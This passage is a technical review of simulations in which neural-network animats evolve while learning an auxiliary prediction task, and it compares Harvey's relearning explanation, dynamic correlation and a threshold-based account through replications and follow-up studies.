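Stone later returned to the older form of the effect, in which a network relearns part of what it used to know, and worked out the mathematics with the statistician Peter Jupp. The theorems in *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) concern a linear network with no hidden units and no squashing function. The network has n weights and first learns two sets of associations perfectly. The sets contain n₁ and n₂ associations, and n₁ + n₂ is no greater than n. Random noise, equally likely to point in any direction, then disturbs the weights. The network relearns only the second set, and Stone and Jupp ask what happens to the first.

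They prove that performance on the first set is more likely to improve than not. With two weights and one association in each set, the probability is 0.68. If n grows while n₁ and n₂ remain fixed shares of it, and the lengths of the input vectors don't vary too widely, the probability approaches 1. They also calculate the size of the benefit, which the circle argument does not. On average, relearning the second set removes a share n₂/n of the error that the noise caused on the first. If a network with 100 weights relearns 50 of its 100 associations, this removes half of the error that the noise caused on the other 50. With 1,000 weights and the same associations, it would remove only a twentieth.

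The noise pushes the weights in n independent directions. Relearning n₂ associations removes the noise in n₂ of those directions and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Because the original weights already satisfied the second set, relearning it can't move the network away from those weights. In Harvey and Stone's experiment, the new task has different ideal weights, so continued training can take the network past its closest point to A and then farther away. Stone and Jupp describe the two mechanisms as unrelated.

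So the theorems support Harvey's explanation less than their subject suggests. Evolved animats predicted no better at birth than first-generation ones, so prediction was a new task rather than an ability that the elite had inherited and mutation had damaged. Stone and Jupp have one theorem about learning a new set in place of the old second set. It shows that, on average, the first set recovers no more than it would have if the old second set had been relearned, but it does not guarantee any recovery.

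The effect of relearning also depends on how the weights were disturbed. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that when weights decay towards zero instead of drifting at random, relearning one part makes the other part worse. The animats' mutations resemble random drift, the favourable case, because they add positive and negative numbers with equal probability.

### Harvey's vector model

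Harvey, in *Is There Another New Factor in Evolution?* (1997), did away with the grid, the food and the network. Carse and Oreland describe the model. A genotype G is a list of 50 real numbers, in other words a point in a space of 50 dimensions. Selection favours genotypes that end up close to a fixed point E, the evolutionary target. Learning consists of one step towards a different fixed point T, the learning target, and covers a fraction d of the distance:

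G′ = G + d(T − G)

Fitness depends on how close G′ is to E, but offspring inherit G. With a genetic algorithm much like the one from 1994, the learning populations again did better on average than those that didn't learn. Since E and T are just two points, nothing about T could help an individual find E. The animats' two tasks require some of the same information, but in Harvey's model the effect appears without any such overlap.

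A little algebra shows when to expect the effect. (The calculation is a simplified illustration that uses Harvey's learning rule. It is not his own analysis.) Suppose that the elite sits exactly at E, and that mutation adds a random vector m which has no preferred direction and an average squared length of M. Let D be the squared distance from E to T. After learning, a mutant's distance from E consists of two parts:

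G′ − E = (1 − d)m + d(T − E)

Learning shrinks the mutation by the factor 1 − d and adds a pull towards T. Squaring this and averaging over mutations removes the cross term, because m points towards T as often as away from it. The expected squared error is

(1 − d)²M + d²D

Without learning, the expected error would be M. Learning therefore helps only if d is less than 2M/(M + D), and it helps most when d is half that value. If M = 1 and D = 9, learning helps as long as d is below 0.2. At d = 0.1, the expected error is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, a modest improvement on 1. At d = 0.5, it is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.50, so learning makes the error much larger.

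This is Hinton's trade-off between noise and bias again, and it severely limits how far learning can usefully go. In the 1994 simulation, mutation adds a random number between −1 and +1 to five weights, which gives an M of 5/3. If the best weights for prediction were 10 units away, D would be 100, and learning would make the average animat worse if it moved the weights more than about 3% of the way there. The animats learn for 5,000 steps. Carse and Oreland report that Harvey expected the effect mainly where learning is limited and mutations are fairly large.

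### How evolution can compensate for learning

The calculation so far keeps the elite at E, but selection would not leave it there. Fitness depends on where an individual is after learning, so the best genotype is the one that learning carries to E. Setting G′ equal to E and solving for G gives

G* = (E − dT)/(1 − d)

This point lies on the line through T and E, beyond E on the side away from T. Its offset from E compensates for the pull of learning towards T. Learning still shrinks the mutations in mutants of an elite at G* by the factor 1 − d, so their expected squared error is (1 − d)²M, which is below M for every d between 0 and 1.

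In a one-dimensional example, E is at 0 and T is at 3, so D is 9. Every mutation is a jump of 1 to the left or right, and learning covers half the distance to T. Mutants of an elite at 0 start at −1 and 1 and end at 1 and 2, with squared errors from E of 1 and 4 and an average of 2.50. The compensated elite is at −3. Its mutants start at −4 and −2 and end at −0.5 and 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 each. Without learning, these mutants stay at −4 and −2, and their average squared error is 10.

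| Starting point of the elite | Average error of its mutants, with learning | Average error of its mutants, without learning |
|---|---|---|
| At E, d = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Compensated, d = 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| At E, d = 0.5 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Compensated, d = 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 |

With compensation, heavy learning goes from the worst case to the best, but the population now depends on the learning it evolved with. The compensated elite does no better after learning than an elite at E does without it, since both have zero error. Learning improves the average score by reducing the effect of mutations, and leaves the best possible score unchanged. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi found the same pattern.

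Nolfi and Floreano, in reply to Harvey, propose much the same for the animats: the population settles to one side of the best foraging weights, so that individuals moving towards better prediction spend most of their lives near those weights. Over a life with many learning steps, the best starting point is one from which the path crosses E along the way, since the weights cannot stay at E throughout. If learning slows down as the weights near T, the crossing should come early. If each step covers a constant fraction of the remaining distance, and a lifetime of learning covers about 86% of the initial distance to T, then the starting point with the smallest average squared error leads to E a little more than a quarter of the way through life. Such an individual would forage poorly at birth, best when young and slowly worse in old age, as the evolved animats did.

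Stone proved something similar for linear networks in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007). Each of 1,000 networks had 20 weights and needed to get 20 associations right, but learned only ten of them during life. Stone showed that, from some starting weights, learning those ten produces all 20 perfectly, and that selection pushes populations towards those weights. In his simulations, this made skills evolve faster than in networks that couldn't learn, or in which learning one half of the associations had no effect on the other. This is an easier case than Harvey's, since the learned half also counted towards fitness.

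Stone's networks also avoid a limit of the vector model. In that model, the compensated genotype has to lie further and further from E as d approaches 1, and an individual that learns completely ends up at T wherever it started. In a network with more weights than the learned task needs, many weight settings perform the task equally well, so complete learning can end at different settings depending on where it began. Selection can then favor a starting point that leads to a good setting.

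### Where the explanations disagree

The vector model contains part of each explanation. Mutations shrink by the factor 1 − d, which is the recovery that Harvey described. The elite shifts from E to G*, which is what Nolfi, Elman and Parisi described as selection for starting points from which learning leads to higher fitness.

We can measure both with the inner product introduced at the start. If fitness falls off as half the squared distance from E, and prediction error grows as half the squared distance from T, one small learning step at a point w changes fitness by about r(w − E)·(w − T). This change is zero at E itself and averages rM for mutants scattered around E, or r when M is 1. The average is positive even though nothing has selected for it, because mutants of an elite at a peak are below the peak and the step shrinks their displacement. For the unmutated genotype compensated for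 d = 0.5, the change is 18r. Under both explanations, a learning step tends to raise fitness. They differ over whether random damage around a peak is enough for this or whether selection has to move the population to a suitable place.

Harvey expected that the elite's history would not matter. In a passage that Carse and Oreland quote, he writes that one could replace the elite with a network trained by backpropagation to find food, and should expect similar responses after disturbing the weights. If he is right, mutated animats from a population that evolved without learning should also benefit when they first learn to predict. Dynamic correlation gives no reason to expect this, because selection in such a population could not have favoured starting points that suit prediction learning.

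The two explanations also predict different results for animats that evolved with learning and then receive a different learning task. The new task should help too if any learning tends to undo mutations, but the benefit should disappear if the population has compensated for one particular task. In the one-dimensional example, moving T from 3 to −3 would leave the compensated elite at −3 for life, with an error of 9.

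If the first of these tests showed that learning harms animats from a population that had never learned, the result would contradict what Harvey expected of the 1994 simulation. It wouldn't refute the geometry behind his argument, which predicts harm whenever d is larger than 2M/(M + D). It would mean that the animats learn too much for recovery from mutation to be enough without compensation.

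## Experiments that separate the explanations

One can test Harvey's explanation directly against dynamic correlation by taking animats whose ancestors never learned, letting mutation disturb them as usual, and switching learning on. Harvey expected such animats to benefit from learning.

### Animats that learn for the first time

In an experiment published in 1999, Nolfi evolved animats with the full network, including the prediction units, but without any learning. He then took individuals from successive generations and let them learn to predict. They carried the same kind of new mutations as animats in a learning population, so if learning tends to undo mutations, they should have found more food. Nolfi and Floreano report that the animats found significantly less.

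The network's structure helps explain this. In a population that never learns, the weights leading to the prediction units drift at random. When learning starts, backpropagation therefore changes the hidden units in ways that selection has never tested, and these changes are more likely to harm than help an animat that already forages well.

These animats were able to learn the prediction task, so an inability to learn it does not explain the harm. Floreano and Urzelai report in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents* that networks evolved without learning, once given prediction outputs, learned to predict better than random networks did. Networks evolved with learning learned better still. This helps explain the evolved aptitude for prediction. Part of it comes from selection for foraging alone, which produces hidden units that prediction can also use, and part comes from selection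 in the presence of learning. But animats from the non-learning population became worse at finding food as they learned to predict, even though they had these useful hidden units and learned quite well.

Floreano and Urzelai also distinguish two ways in which the fitness surface and the learning surface could match. In a static correlation, the peaks and valleys of both surfaces lie at the same weights, so good foragers would also be good predictors from birth, which the evolved animats were not. In a dynamic correlation, only the changes along a path have to agree.

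Nolfi saw the result as support for the view that a learning population settles to one side of the best foraging weights, so that learning carries each animat past them. He writes in his paper's abstract that the effect, at least in the case he considers, can only be the result of an interaction between learning and evolution. His experiment refutes the prediction that learning would help any mutated forager in this simulation, but it doesn't explain why learning populations eat more than those that don't learn. Suppose learning moves every animat four units along a line during its life, at a steady pace. An animat born at the best weights is then two units away from them on average, and one born two units short is only one unit away. An animat that never learns can spend its whole life at the best weights. Starting to one side therefore reduces the harm that learning does but gives a learning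 population no advantage over one that doesn't learn, so the higher average must have some further cause.

### The gain appears only after mutation

Carse and Oreland looked for that cause in their replication, using a measurement that the 1994 experiment had lacked. Before mutation, a new generation consists of exact copies of its 20 parents, so the parents' average score is what the new generation would score without mutation. Carse and Oreland plotted this average for every generation, and the curves with and without learning were virtually identical. The learning populations' advantage appeared only after mutation had altered the copies.

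This rules out the simplest meaning of "learning helps evolution", that learning leads selection to better foragers. Carse and Oreland concluded that learning instead reduces the damage mutation does to the average. Harvey held the same view, and they at first suspected that his mechanism was responsible. The next experiment tested that mechanism.

### Eight averages

Carse and Oreland took the best animat from the last generation of each of the 40 runs. They tested each elite with learning off and with learning on, regardless of how it had evolved. They also made 2,000 mutants of each elite and tested those in the same two ways. The table gives the average number of food items eaten in a lifetime, with standard deviations in brackets.

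| | Elites, learning off | Elites, learning on | Their mutants, learning off | Their mutants, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved without learning | 674 (83) | 242 (150) | 351 (62) | 192 (96) |
| Evolved with learning | 490 (137) | 646 (93) | 315 (66) | 406 (57) |

When the elites that had evolved without learning had to learn, their average food intake fell by almost two thirds, from 674 to 242. The standard deviation of 150 is large relative to the new average, so some lost much more than others. The drop by itself does not count against Harvey's explanation, because an elite has no mutations to recover from.

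His prediction about the mutants of these elites failed. The mutants ate 351 items without learning and 192 with it. The drop is about six times its standard error, which measures how much an average over 20 elites is likely to vary by chance. Nolfi's result therefore holds in a second, independently written version of the simulation.

By contrast, learning to predict improved foraging by about a third in the elites that had evolved with learning, from 490 items eaten with learning off to 646 with it on. Their mutants improved too, from 315 to 406. These animats were born with weights from which learning to predict also improves foraging, and Carse and Oreland accept that they fit the description of dynamic correlation.

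To see how much mutation harms each population in practice, we have to compare its elites and mutants under the conditions in which they evolved. Without learning, the average falls from 674 items for elites to 351 for mutants, a loss of 48%. With learning, it falls from 646 to 406, a loss of 37%. The elites of the two populations differ by 28 items, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The mutants differ by 55 items in favour of the learning population, which is nearly three standard errors, and this is the difference that needs explaining.

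The same table offers some evidence on whether learning produces this advantage by undoing mutations. If it did, mutation should reduce the food intake of the same elites by less with learning on than with learning off. For the elites that evolved with learning, mutation reduced intake by 36% with learning off (from 490 items to 315) and by 37% with learning on. Learning also added 156 items to the intake of the unmutated elites but only 91 to that of their mutants, although the unmutated elites had no new mutations to undo.

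These comparisons are suggestive but not conclusive. An animat that eats 490 items has less to lose than one that eats 646, so the 36% figure may understate the harm from mutation. Learning reduced intake by 432 items in the elites that evolved without it, but by only 159 in their mutants. Learning may have repaired some of the mutants' damage while doing greater damage of its own, or poor foragers may have less food to lose.

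The experiment also differs from the prediction in how the replacement network was produced. Harvey wrote of replacing the elite with a network that a teacher had trained to find food. Carse and Oreland used evolved networks instead, on the grounds that any good forager should do. But a teacher would have trained the action outputs towards exact targets of 0 and 1, and so away from the 0.5 threshold between one action and another. Evolved outputs only have to fall on the right side of that threshold. A taught network might therefore withstand both mutation and later learning better than an evolved one that behaves in the same way.

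### Learning the angle the other way round

The two explanations also imply different results when animats that evolved with one learning task are given another. Carse and Oreland tested this on mutants of the elites that had evolved with learning. The mutants' ancestors had learned to predict the angle of the food measured clockwise. The mutants had to learn to predict it measured anticlockwise, though their sensors still gave it clockwise. This learning made them worse at finding food, as we should expect if the population had compensated for one particular kind of learning.

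But the new task is a rather severe test of Harvey's idea. Measuring the angle anticlockwise keeps the information the same, but the output that used to rise as the food moved clockwise now has to fall, so many of the changes that backpropagation makes will also go in the opposite direction. A task that had nothing to do with the position of food would have been closer to the unrelated tasks in Harvey and Stone's experiments, and might have done less damage or even some good. The anticlockwise test shows that these animats don't benefit from just any learning, but it doesn't show how closely a new task would have to resemble the old one to help them.

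### Action outputs near the threshold

Carse and Oreland found neither explanation sufficient, so they proposed a third. It starts from the rounding of the two action outputs, which creates the plateaus and cliffs in the fitness surface.

Two animats may both choose the right action in a common situation, one with a relevant output of 0.51 and the other with 0.60. If neither learns, they behave identically and leave the same number of offspring. But their outputs differ in how well they withstand mutation. If a mutation adds a random number between −1 and +1 to the weight linking a hidden unit with an activation of 0.6 to a logistic output unit, it has a 47% chance of pushing the output of 0.51 below the threshold of 0.5, and a 16% chance for the output of 0.60. An output above about 0.65 would be safe from any single mutation of this kind.

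Learning lets selection act on the difference between the two animats. If learning lowers the sum reaching the action unit by 0.10, as in the earlier example, the output of 0.51 falls to about 0.485, which is below the threshold, and the first animat makes a wrong move. The output of 0.60 falls to about 0.58, and the second animat still makes the same move. The first animat now eats less than the second and is less likely to reproduce. After many generations, the population consists mostly of animats whose outputs are further from the threshold, and mutation harms fewer of their offspring.

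On this account, the gain in the average is a by-product. Learning disturbs the weights during life, which weeds out animats that a small disturbance would ruin, and those that tolerate learning also tolerate mutation. The idea is close to Parisi and Nolfi's claim that learning gives evolution information about the surroundings of each candidate for reproduction, but the benefit is smaller than they had in mind. Selection only moves the weights further from a sharp drop in fitness, so the parents are no better, but more of their offspring survive mutation in good condition.

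Carse and Oreland supported this with three sets of measurements. First, they recorded how far both action outputs were from 0.5 for each of the 5,000 actions in an elite's life and added up the distances. The average total was 2,094 for elites that evolved without learning and 2,375 for those that evolved with it. The difference is statistically significant but not large, with an average distance per output of about 0.21 without learning and 0.24 with it.

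Next, they took whichever of the two outputs was nearer the threshold and compared its total distance from the threshold with how much food each elite lost to mutation. The correlation was −0.89 among elites that evolved without learning and −0.60 among those that evolved with it, so in both groups, elites that operated closer to the threshold tended to lose more. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in losses associated with distance, which is 79% without learning but only 36% with it.

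Finally, they tracked the average distance in whole populations for 200 generations. With and without learning, it started at about the same value, fell in the first few generations and then rose, but it rose faster in the populations that learned. Populations that evolve without learning also move away from the threshold, because lineages whose offspring keep failing die out. If learning only speeds this up, its advantage in average food intake might shrink in very long runs.

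### Problems with the threshold account

These measurements fit the account, but Carse and Oreland didn't experimentally vary the distance from the threshold. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the distance protects the animats or is only correlated with whatever does.

The size of the weights is an obvious candidate. Suppose we multiply all 14 weights leading to the action units by three. This triples every sum reaching those units without changing its sign, so the animat behaves exactly as before, but its outputs move away from 0.5. A mutation of up to 1 in one of these weights then matters less, because the other contributions to the sum are larger. But learning would flip the same actions as before, because it works by changing the hidden units, and the effect of those changes has also tripled. So a network can be further from the threshold, and less affected by some mutations,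 without being less affected by learning. In such a network, the penalty that Carse and Oreland attribute to learning would play no part.

Their comparison of the two groups has another weakness. They measured the elites that had evolved with learning while those elites were learning, but measured the other elites with no learning taking place. Some of the extra distance may therefore come from changes during life, which offspring don't inherit.

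The table also shows that protection from disturbance can't be the full explanation. An animat whose actions were too far from the threshold for learning to change them would forage about equally well with learning on or off. But the elites that evolved with learning ate 156 more items with it on, so learning must have changed many of their actions, mostly for the better.

Thresholds also cannot be necessary for the effect in general. Harvey's vector model has no actions or rounding, and its fitness changes smoothly with distance, but learning still raised the average. If Carse and Oreland are right about why the average rises in the grid world, a different mechanism produces the same pattern in the vector model.

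Two changes to the simulation would test their account directly. The first would be to remove the abrupt switches between actions that rounding creates, for example by letting each output set the probability of an action. If rounding is responsible, the gain in the average should shrink or disappear. The second would be to replace backpropagation with small random changes to the same weights during life. The animats would learn nothing from these changes, but the changes would penalise outputs near the threshold, as learning is supposed to, so they should also produce populations that withstand mutation better.

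### How the three explanations stand

Dynamic correlation has the most direct evidence if we treat it as a description of where learning populations end up. Learning to predict helps animats whose ancestors learned to predict and harms those whose ancestors did not, and two groups of researchers independently found that harm. A learning population also seems unlikely to do well without this correlation. If its mutants had responded to learning as the non-learning population's did, they would have eaten around 192 items on average instead of 406.

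But being suited to learning only brings the learning population's elites level with elites that never learn, while the learning population's average is higher than the non-learners' average. Carse and Oreland therefore say that dynamic correlation is undoubtedly present but doesn't seem to explain the result that made the 1994 paper interesting. Their evidence supports this, although it can't rule out that compensation and recovery from mutation acted together, as in the vector model. The losses were similar with learning on (37%) and off (36%), which gives no sign that they did.

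Relearning was a reasonable suggestion because Harvey and Stone had shown that it happens in real networks. In the animats, the harm from learning clearly outweighs any recovery. This may well be because the animats learn too much. Mutants from a non-learning population might still benefit slightly from a learning rate a hundred times lower. Nolfi's experiment and Carse and Oreland's show that relearning doesn't explain the gain at the settings that produced it, but it may still occur in some evolving populations.

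That leaves the threshold account as the best candidate for the extra 55 items, mainly because it predicts a gain where Carse and Oreland found one, among mutated offspring of equally good parents. It is still the least tested of the three. Carse and Oreland presented it as tentative in their conference paper and called the measurements early results, but the abstract of their journal version (2000, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*) describes it as empirically justified. There seems to have been no published reply from Harvey or Nolfi, and no experiment that removes the thresholds from the original grid world.

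## Whether the effect holds with other tasks, worlds and training methods

If Carse and Oreland are right that the higher average comes from rounding two outputs to 0 or 1, a detail of one small program, the 1994 result may not extend far beyond that program. Other researchers have changed the learning task, the world or the training method, but few kept both features that made the original design informative: a learning task that differs from the evolutionary task, and a comparison group that evolves without learning.

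### Learning something unrelated to food

An animat needs some of the same information to predict where food will appear as it does to reach the food. If learning populations did well only because of this overlap, a learning task unrelated to food shouldn't help them.

According to Nolfi and Floreano's review, the learning populations in *Learning, Behavior and Evolution* (Parisi, Nolfi and Cecconi, 1992) also did better when the learning task and the evolutionary task were clearly "uncorrelated". The review doesn't name the tasks or give any figures, and Harvey writes in the abstract of his 1997 paper that the learning task "may or may not be" uncorrelated with the evolutionary one. His own vector model shows the effect with unrelated targets, but there is much less evidence for animats with neural networks.

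It also matters whether all animats learn the same unrelated task. If every animat in every generation learns one arbitrary rule, such as giving an output of 1 when the food is an even number of cells away, the rule is useless for foraging but changes the hidden units in much the same way each generation. Selection can then favour starting weights that compensate for that change. If each animat instead gets its own arbitrary rule at birth, selection cannot favour weights that compensate for any particular change. Any remaining benefit would have to come from recovery after mutation, or from selection for networks that tolerate disturbance. Comparing the two conditions would separate compensation from the other explanations better than a single unrelated task can.

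In Carse and Oreland's test, switching to anticlockwise prediction made the animats worse at foraging. The switch came after the animats had evolved, so the result doesn't show that anticlockwise prediction is a worse task to evolve with. Suppose food lies directly to the right, so that its clockwise angle is 0.25 of a circle, and a network predicts 0.35. The error is 0.10. If the weight from a hidden unit to this output is 1.5, the hidden unit receives a correction proportional to 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15. A network with a weight of −1.5 in the same place, and all the other weights into that output also reversed, would predict 0.65. The anticlockwise target is 0.75, so the error is −0.10 and the correction is proportional to (−0.10) × (−1.5) = 0.15. The hidden units of the two networks therefore change in exactly the same way.

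Every network that suits clockwise prediction thus has a mirror image that suits anticlockwise prediction equally well. The exception is food straight ahead, where the angle jumps between zero and a full circle, unless the simulation codes that angle to match. Mutation adds positive and negative numbers equally often, so a population that learned the anticlockwise task from the start should evolve about as well as one that learned the clockwise task. The harm came from changing the task, so we can learn a lot from it about what the animats had adapted to, but little about which tasks could produce the effect.

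### Robots in a continuous arena

Nayak and Fox kept prediction as the learning task but changed almost everything else. Their experiment was a student course project with one run of each version, so it can only suggest where the effect might fail.

The simulation put a wheeled robot in a round arena with a radius of about four metres and 16 pucks for food. The robot's network has nine inputs. Two give the current motor settings and seven come from the sensors: three sonar readings, the distance to a puck, and three bits for whether the nearest puck is to the left, in the centre or to the right. The network has four hidden units, whose activations are fed back in at the next step, giving the robot a short memory that the animats lacked. Two of the nine outputs set the motors and seven predict the next sensor readings. As in 1994, backpropagation does not change the weights from the hidden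 units to the motor outputs. Each generation had 20 robots, each robot lived for three minutes (about 1,720 steps), and evolution ran for 50 generations.

Over the 50 generations, the best robot in each generation ate an average of 10.10 pucks in the population without learning and 8.92 in the population with it. Nayak and Fox report this difference as statistically significant, but their test treats the 50 successive generations of a single run as independent, even though each generation descends from the one before.

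They found no significant overall difference in the population averages. They describe a small lead for the learning population up to generation 40 and a larger lead for the non-learning population afterwards. At least two of the reported figures must be wrong. They report the early lead as highly significant but give a t value of 0.433, which is well within the range of chance. For the last ten generations, the printed averages are 7.30 pucks for the learners and 4.61 for the non-learners, the reverse of what the text and the graph show. These two averages are probably swapped.

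If we accept the general pattern, it fits the threshold account well. The robots' motor outputs set their speed and turning directly, with no rounding, so a small change in a weight produces a small change in movement. Carse and Oreland's explanation implies that learning should lose its advantage in such a world. But the robots also had fewer hidden units, more to predict and a memory, and they evolved in a smaller population under a different selection scheme. Any of these differences could have removed the advantage.

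Nayak and Fox themselves suggest that the early benefit had little to do with prediction. Most successful robots drove in circles and ran into pucks by accident. A robot whose weights never change keeps driving round the same circle, while one whose weights keep changing drives circles of different sizes and covers more ground. Late in the run, some robots without learning evolved a better strategy. They turned on the spot until they faced a puck, then curved toward it, occasionally backing up to keep it in view. Nayak and Fox suspect that the learning robots couldn't keep such a strategy because their weights kept changing. They didn't test this. A third population, whose weights drifted at random during life, would have shown whether any change in the weights produces the same effect.

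Nayak and Fox did reproduce one finding from the grid world. They took the best robot from the last generation of each population and gave it five trials with learning on and five with learning off. Both robots ate far more pucks under the conditions in which their ancestors had evolved. They tested only two robots, but the result agrees with Nolfi's experiment and with Carse and Oreland's. In three separately written programs, animats or robots from a population that never learned did worse once they had to learn. The higher average in learning populations has been reproduced less consistently. Carse and Oreland found it in a close copy of the grid world, but Nayak and Fox did not find it in a looser one.

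The inherited aptitude for prediction did not carry over as expected. Robots whose ancestors had never learned to predict ended up with lower prediction errors than those whose ancestors had. Nayak and Fox think that weights good for finding pucks may also be good starting weights for learning to predict, and the non-learning population had become better at finding pucks. But each robot learned from its own movements, so the two groups weren't solving the same prediction problem.

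### Learning that raises fitness itself

Most later work on learning and evolution has no learning task separate from the task used for selection. It can show when learning in general is useful, but not whether learning one task helps a population evolve to do another.

Paolo Pagliuca, an Italian robotics researcher, compared evolution with and without learning on several standard problems in *Learning and Evolution: Factors Influencing an Effective Combination* (2024). He uses "learning" to mean hill-climbing, in which the program makes a random change to an individual, measures its fitness again and keeps the change if fitness has risen. Learning therefore improves the same measure that selection uses. Offspring also inherit the improvements, so inheritance is Lamarckian, unlike in the 1994 simulation.

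Pagliuca gave every method the same total number of evaluation steps, which many earlier comparisons had failed to do. His results varied a great deal from problem to problem:

| Problem | What evolution has to find | Effect of adding hill-climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Five-bit parity | A circuit that detects whether an even number of its five inputs are 1 | Better circuits, found about ten times faster |
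| Double-pole balancing | A controller that moves a cart so that two poles on it stay upright | Significantly better only with fixed starting positions and noise added to the fitness scores |
| Three mathematical functions | Twenty numbers that make the function as small as possible | No significant difference |
| Robot foraging | A controller for one robot that collects food | No significant difference |
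| Social foraging | A controller for two robots that must both reach the food | No significant difference |

On the parity problem without noise, evolution alone took about 53 million steps to reach a nearly perfect circuit, hill-climbing alone took about 7 million, and evolution with hill-climbing took about 5 million. Most of the speedup therefore came from hill-climbing itself rather than from combining it with selection.

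Pagliuca concludes that learning helps when a problem involves little or no interaction between an agent and its environment, and doesn't help robots that move around and change what they sense. This would count against the 1994 result, since the animats are foragers, but his own results don't fit that conclusion very well. Hill-climbing also gave no significant advantage on the mathematical functions, which involve no environment at all.

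His more specific explanation is that many changes to a circuit in the parity problem have no effect on its output, so a search can move a long way without making the circuit worse. In the foraging problems, he says, most random changes make the robot worse, and the time spent testing them is wasted. The foraging runs may also have been too short to settle the question. Each robot's evaluation takes 5,000 steps, and a run lasted five million. If Pagliuca counted every step of every evaluation, as his description of the algorithm suggests, a run tested only about 1,000 robots, compared with about three million circuits in the parity runs. The foraging scores were still rising when the runs ended. He also took the settings for those runs from earlier work instead of tuning them.

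Another reason not to apply his foraging result to the animats is that their learning requires no extra evaluations. A hill-climbing robot needs a complete extra evaluation to test each change, whereas an animat learns to predict from steps it already takes while looking for food, which adds only computing time. Backpropagation's changes are also consistent rather than random, so the population can adapt to them through selection even if they are bad for foraging.

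### When the world changes between generations

The most familiar reason for learning is that the environment changes, but the rules of the grid world never did. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals whose environment does change. Like the animats, these animals learn from prediction error, but they predict how good a food item will be to eat.

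Every food item gives off a cue, such as a colour, which the model represents as a number on a circle. Items near one point on the circle are the most nutritious, and quality falls off on both sides along a bell curve. A small network takes the cue as its input and predicts the quality. At the start of life, the animal samples items without eating them, and after each sample it changes the four weights that lead to the output:

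Δw = L(Q − Qₚ)x

Here Q is the true quality, Qₚ the predicted quality, x the activity of the hidden unit at the other end of the connection, and L the animal's inherited learning rate. With L = 0.5, a true quality of 0.7, a prediction of 0.3 and an activity of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1. After learning, the animal forages for the rest of its life. At each step it meets five items and eats the one it predicts is best. Its offspring inherit its original weights, with occasional mutations.

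The predictions here decide what the animal eats, so better predictions almost always mean more energy. Predicting well and eating well differ only slightly as goals. An animal that overestimated every item by the same amount would predict badly but still choose perfectly, because only the ranking matters. In the 1994 network, by contrast, the prediction outputs did not influence behaviour.

In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, whether learning helped depended on how much the world changed. When the most nutritious cue moved a long way every generation, animals that couldn't learn chose no better than at random, and their average choice had 41% of the quality of the best item available. When the cue moved only slightly, once every 100 generations, animals without learning evolved to choose practically as well as the others. They also gained more energy over their lives, because they spent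 no time sampling. Kozielska and Weissing then let the length of the learning period evolve. In a world that changed every generation, it settled at around 17 steps of a 500-step life. In the most stable worlds, it usually shrank towards zero. Learning was also less likely to evolve when life lasted only 50 steps, since each step of sampling then took up 2% of the animal's life.

By this reasoning, learning should have disappeared from the grid world, but the animats had no gene that could switch it off. In Carse and Oreland's best animats from learning populations, a mutation that switched learning off would have reduced the food they collected by about a quarter, and selection would have removed the mutation. Learning could therefore persist because the population had adapted to it, even if a population that had never learned would do equally well.

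Kozielska and Weissing ran into a related problem. In their simulations, learning doesn't help a random network, so evolution may remove it before the network becomes good enough to use it. To avoid this, they fixed the learning period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations and only then let it evolve. Even so, some populations lost learning under conditions in which others kept it and did better. In some populations, learning disappeared and later evolved again. Kozielska and Weissing suspect that the networks of some populations were harder to teach, but they could not confirm this.

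*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, a 2025 follow-up, uses the same food problem and network but also lets animals learn from one another. Its results broadly agree with the usual expectation that neither individual nor social learning evolves in a constant world, that animals learn for themselves in a rapidly changing one, and that learning from others is beneficial when the world changes at a moderate rate. As in the earlier model, what the animals learn directly helps them find food.

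### Prediction as an auxiliary task

The closest modern relative of the 1994 design comes from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its network to collect more reward. When rewards are rare, most steps give the agent little to learn from, so the designer may add an auxiliary task, which is an extra learning task meant to help with the main one. Prediction is a popular choice because every step provides a target, which also made it attractive in 1994.

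The usual network has separate outputs for each task and shared layers below them. An agent in a maze might find a reward only once in every thousand steps. To predict what it will see next, it needs hidden units that respond differently to a corner, a dead end and an open corridor. These units can form long before the agent has found many rewards, and it then has to learn only what to do in each place. Prediction also affected action through shared hidden units in the animats. But backpropagation could never change the weights leading to their actions, so an animat, unlike a reinforcement learner, could not learn to make better use of its new hidden units.

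The designer usually adds the two errors together:

L = L_main + λ L_aux

The number λ sets how much the auxiliary task counts. To see what this does, take a network with a single weight w, a main error of ½w², which is smallest at 0, and an auxiliary error of ½(w − 3)², which is smallest at 3. These are the positions of the evolutionary and learning targets in the earlier one-dimensional example. Gradient descent on the sum ends at

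w = 3λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the weight ends at about 0.27, close to the best weight for the main task. If the agent learned only the auxiliary task, as the animats did, the weight would end at 3. The main error keeps the weight near the main task's best value. An animat has no such error to learn from during its life, so only selection, acting on the starting weights, can protect its foraging.

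The example also shows how an auxiliary task can help early in training and do harm later. If w starts at 5, both errors push it down until it reaches 3, so the agent improves faster with the auxiliary task. Below 3, the auxiliary error pushes it back up and keeps it from reaching 0. A real network has many weights and may be able to satisfy both tasks at once, in which case the auxiliary task does no lasting harm. But if the network has too few hidden units, the tasks compete for them.

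Max Jaderberg, Volodymyr Mnih, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind made auxiliary tasks well known with *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). Their agent, UNREAL, had to learn to change patches of pixels on the screen as much as possible, and to predict from a few recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. It also learned more from stored experience than the baseline agent. In a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average than the baseline and reached 87% of an expert human player's score.

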